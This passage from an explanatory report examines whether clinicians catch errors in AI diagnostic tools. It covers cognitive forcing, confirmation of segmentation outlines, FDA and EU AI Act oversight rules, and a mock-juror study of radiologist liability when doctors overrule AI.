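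Showing examples of only one disease is probably a weakness of the method. An X-ray that the AI mistakes for pneumothorax probably looks somewhat like a real case, so the comparison may support the wrong diagnosis. Adding examples of the AI's second choice would let the physician judge which disease fits better. It would also help with the fourth step, because a physician who rejects the AI's diagnosis still has to choose among 13 other answers.

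### Checks that clinicians have to complete

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Examples include asking the clinician for an independent diagnosis, showing the advice only on request, and delaying its display. Fogliato and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, write that such steps reduced reliance on AI and improved performance but took more time.

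Evidence from medical decisions is less encouraging. Schlicker and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in their heart-sound experiment and found no overall gain in accuracy.

Cognitive forcing has also had disappointing results in diagnosis without AI. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) gave doctors written cases designed to provoke biased reasoning, and some of the doctors also did an exercise meant to counteract it. According to a summary of the trial on the patient-safety site PSNet (2019), the exercise didn't improve their accuracy, although they believed it worked.

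Doctors can be trained to question AI instead of relying on checks built into the software, but training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether they resisted the errors better than untrained physicians would have.

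None of the studies reviewed here required clinicians to confirm every region of a segmentation map or every feature that an AI had detected. Fogliato and colleagues' experiment came closest, with a separate answer field for each of the 33 findings. But every field defaulted to "no," so a radiologist could submit an answer without examining every finding. In the lymphoma study, doctors were asked after each scan whether the AI had added or missed anything, but not whether each outline was right.

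Required confirmation would target the second step by making clinicians open every part of the output. Telling people to check isn't enough, since about a third of the lay participants who could edit an AI's features never did, despite instructions to fix any that were wrong. A required click would leave a record for each feature, but a hurried clinician could still click "correct" 22 times without looking at the photograph.

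Confirmation would also take time, even when the AI has made no mistake. If confirming an outline took ten seconds (an invented figure), checking all 2,042 outlines in the lung cancer study would take 5.7 hours, an average of about 80 seconds of checking for every false outline in the set. That might be acceptable before major surgery, if clinicians recognized most of the false outlines. To find out whether they do, researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same outlines, require only one group to confirm each outline, and record the time taken, the errors caught, and the correct stages that became incorrect.

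## Laws and lawsuits that assume clinicians can check AI

US and EU rules both rely on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes, but they mainly address whether clinicians are able to check the advice, not how often clinicians catch errors. US research on mock jurors suggests that a doctor who spots a possible error takes a legal risk by overruling the AI.

### The US exemption for software that clinicians can review

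The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software can count as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. According to the text of the law on govinfo, the US government's publications site, exempt software must meet four conditions:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
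2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations," so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains how the agency interprets the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed and validated it, and which patients it is for. For each patient, the software should also point out problems such as missing or unexpected data. The FDA warns against information overload and suggests showing the most relevant information first. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

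In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a patient's record and mammography report to list options for follow-up. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites but doesn't adequately disclose what information it takes from the record, how varied the training cases were or which variables influenced the recommendation. The software therefore fails the fourth condition and counts as a device.

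Software for urgent decisions also fails this criterion, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency also says that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. The evidence on time pressure is less clear, since the countdown in the tumor-cell experiment didn't make harmful changes more frequent.

The FDA can also withdraw the exemption by formal order if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. In deciding this, it must consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

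### Software that analyzes images

Most of the systems in the experiments fail the first condition. The FDA counts both identifying abnormal structures and measuring the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as image analysis. Its definition of a medical image includes pathology slides and photographs of skin. Software that draws a segmentation map on a scan is therefore a device, even if clinicians can easily check the map.

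Under this rule, two similar products can be regulated differently. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings, including a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, if a professional reviews the draft and the software meets the other conditions. Software that finds the abnormalities in the image stays under FDA oversight.

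Products built like the two models in the Seoul experiment could therefore be regulated differently, because one model worked from radiologists' descriptions and the other from the images. The product using descriptions could face less regulation, although it would repeat any mistake in them.

The guidance doesn't cover requirements for software that counts as a device, so it doesn't settle what an image-reading AI has to show its users. Basu and colleagues note that the FDA, in a separate 2025 draft on devices that use AI, expects clinicians to be able to identify when a model is wrong.

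### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and for deployers, such as hospitals, which use them. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains.

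Article 13 of the Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that allows human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026. Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable the people who oversee a system, "as appropriate and proportionate," to understand its capacities and limitations, detect and address anomalies, remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias," and disregard or override the output.

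A segmentation map could help a provider meet these duties, but Article 14 doesn't prescribe a particular display. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, and a provider's warning about overreliance doesn't change that. The analysis also discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. A provider could show that its manual includes a warning, but it is unclear what would prove that a radiologist remained aware of the risk on her fortieth scan of the day.

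The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The main dates for medical devices are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit where device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | Transparency and oversight duties begin to apply to high-risk medical devices |
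| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. Providers can keep selling new copies of an exempt system. A private clinic could therefore buy software in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14, because the first copy went on sale in 2027.

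The duties may also change before they apply. Articles 13 and 14 are among those the Commission can limit. In December 2025, it proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing reports. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the European Union.

Hospitals already have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the European Union softened this requirement in July, they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

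### Being able to check and catching errors

A developer could meet the FDA's fourth condition or the requirements of Article 14 without knowing how many errors clinicians catch. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software allows independent review. But neither the FDA's text nor Article 14 sets a minimum catch rate or limits the correct-advice loss.

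A display that lets clinicians check an AI can still lower accuracy, as the Moorfields map did. It can also do little to expose a biased model, as the University of Michigan's heat maps did.

Basu and colleagues argue that US and EU rules assume that people who can see inside a model can correct its errors. Their experiment is evidence against trying to correct an AI's answer by adjusting its internal concepts. But no clinicians took part, so it didn't test whether doctors would notice and reject a wrong answer.

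Rules that only make checking possible have a reasonable defense. Clinicians can't check findings they never see, and a hospital can't compare the AI's error rate with the break-even rate unless the developer discloses the error rate. A catch rate would also be hard to write into law, because it depends on the doctors, the cases and the workload as well as the software. Regulators could still ask for a reader study with known errors and require the developer to publish both how many errors clinicians caught and how often they rejected correct advice.

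### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

Neither set of rules decides who pays when a doctor checks the AI's advice and gets it wrong. US courts have few precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability in fields like radiology, according to the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues ran a randomized experiment with simulated lawsuits, published in NEJM AI in June 2025. The participants were 1,334 US adults aged 18 to 89, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In one lawsuit, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

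The researchers varied what the AI had found. When it had flagged the disease that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both percentages were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. Some participants would have sided with the patient whatever the AI had found, so the AI's finding accounts for only part of each percentage.

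Participants judged the radiologist more leniently when the AI had also missed the disease, which is the closest of the simulated cases to a doctor following wrong advice. A radiologist who missed a bleed was legally safer if the AI had missed it too than if the AI had flagged it. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could even be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

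This could discourage doctors from overruling an AI even when the doctors are right. If a doctor dismisses a mark that turns out to be a real tumor, a lawyer can show the jury that the AI had marked it. She gets no legal reward for correctly dismissing a false mark, because the patient is unharmed and nobody sues. She can avoid the legal risk by ordering another test, but the patient bears most of the cost and worry. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries doctors will practice more of this "defensive medicine."

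An invented example shows how the incentive works. A radiologist dismisses a mark if she thinks it has less than a 4% chance of being disease. Suppose that she chose this cutoff purely to limit her legal risk, and that her chance of losing a lawsuit over missed disease would be 55% without an AI's warning and 73% with one. To keep the same legal risk, she would have to lower the cutoff to

4% × 55 / 73 ≈ 3%.

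She would then order tests for marks with a 3% to 4% chance of being disease.

The experiment measured the judgments of potential jurors, not the behavior of doctors, so it is still unknown how often fear of a lawsuit stops a doctor from overruling an AI. The share of participants who side with a patient also isn't the chance of losing at trial, and real doctors care about their patients as well as about being sued.

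Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the share who ruled against the radiologist. When an AI has flagged disease, the relevant figure is the *false discovery rate*, the share of its flags that are false. For the hemorrhage software tested on emergency head CTs, that rate was about 27%. A juror who knows this has less reason to think a doctor was careless to dismiss a flag.

Other findings suggest that a doctor who follows wrong AI advice may still take most of the blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. Bernstein and his colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, which gives doctors a legal reason to check if they have the time.

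In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A shield that protected only doctors who followed the AI would make overruling it riskier, compared with following it, than it is now. Disclosure could help doctors who overrule the AI, because they could show a jury its error rate.

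### One doubtful outline under both systems

Suppose that a patient has lung cancer that surgeons could remove, but an AI outlines a spot in the colon on the PET/CT scan and calls the cancer metastatic. The radiologist thinks the spot is normal bowel activity. She can reject the AI's stage or accept it:

| | The spot is harmless | The spot is a metastasis |
|---|---|---|
| She rejects the AI's stage | The patient gets surgery that may cure the cancer, and there is no injury to sue over | The patient has major surgery with little chance of a cure, and the AI had marked the spot |
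| She accepts the AI's stage | The patient may lose the chance of a cure | The patient gets suitable treatment |

In the US, the software is a device because it analyzes a scan, so the exemption for reviewable advice doesn't apply. FDA clearance or approval wouldn't mean that the software staged this patient correctly, and a malpractice case would depend on whether the radiologist took proper care. The mock-juror experiment covers only the outcome where she overrules a correct AI. Both simulated lawsuits were about missed disease, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor whose patient missed an operation because the doctor accepted a false outline. Missing the operation is serious enough that accepting the AI's stage would not be the cautious choice medically, or perhaps legally.

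Her best option is probably to look for evidence that doesn't come from the AI. She could examine the colon on the ordinary CT, ask a colleague, and request a colonoscopy if doubt remains. She should also record why she thinks the spot is harmless, as evidence that she checked the outline and didn't just overlook it. But further tests can delay treatment, and following up only a quarter of the roughly 255 false outlines in the lung cancer study would mean about 64 unnecessary tests among 306 patients.

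In the EU, Article 14 doesn't yet apply to the software. If the product first goes on sale after 2 August 2028, the provider will have to enable the clinician to detect an anomaly like the false outline and to override the stage, unless the Commission has limited those duties by then. The provider could meet them partly by displaying the outline. If the product was already on sale before that date, she may be using the same display without the provider having any of those legal duties.

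A clinician's power to override the AI doesn't protect her if she is wrong. Gitau points out that the AI Act doesn't resolve how to divide responsibility among a clinician who accepted bad advice, a developer whose model was overconfident and a hospital that installed it without adequate safeguards. The mock-juror results may not apply in EU countries, where judges usually decide medical negligence cases.

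Gitau recommends requiring clinicians to explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the patient's record, and designing software so that disagreeing takes little effort. In this case, the radiologist might have to mark the colon outline as "tumor," "not tumor" or "uncertain" and could add a short reason. If rejecting an outline required a written explanation but accepting it took one click, the software would add to the legal pressure to accept.
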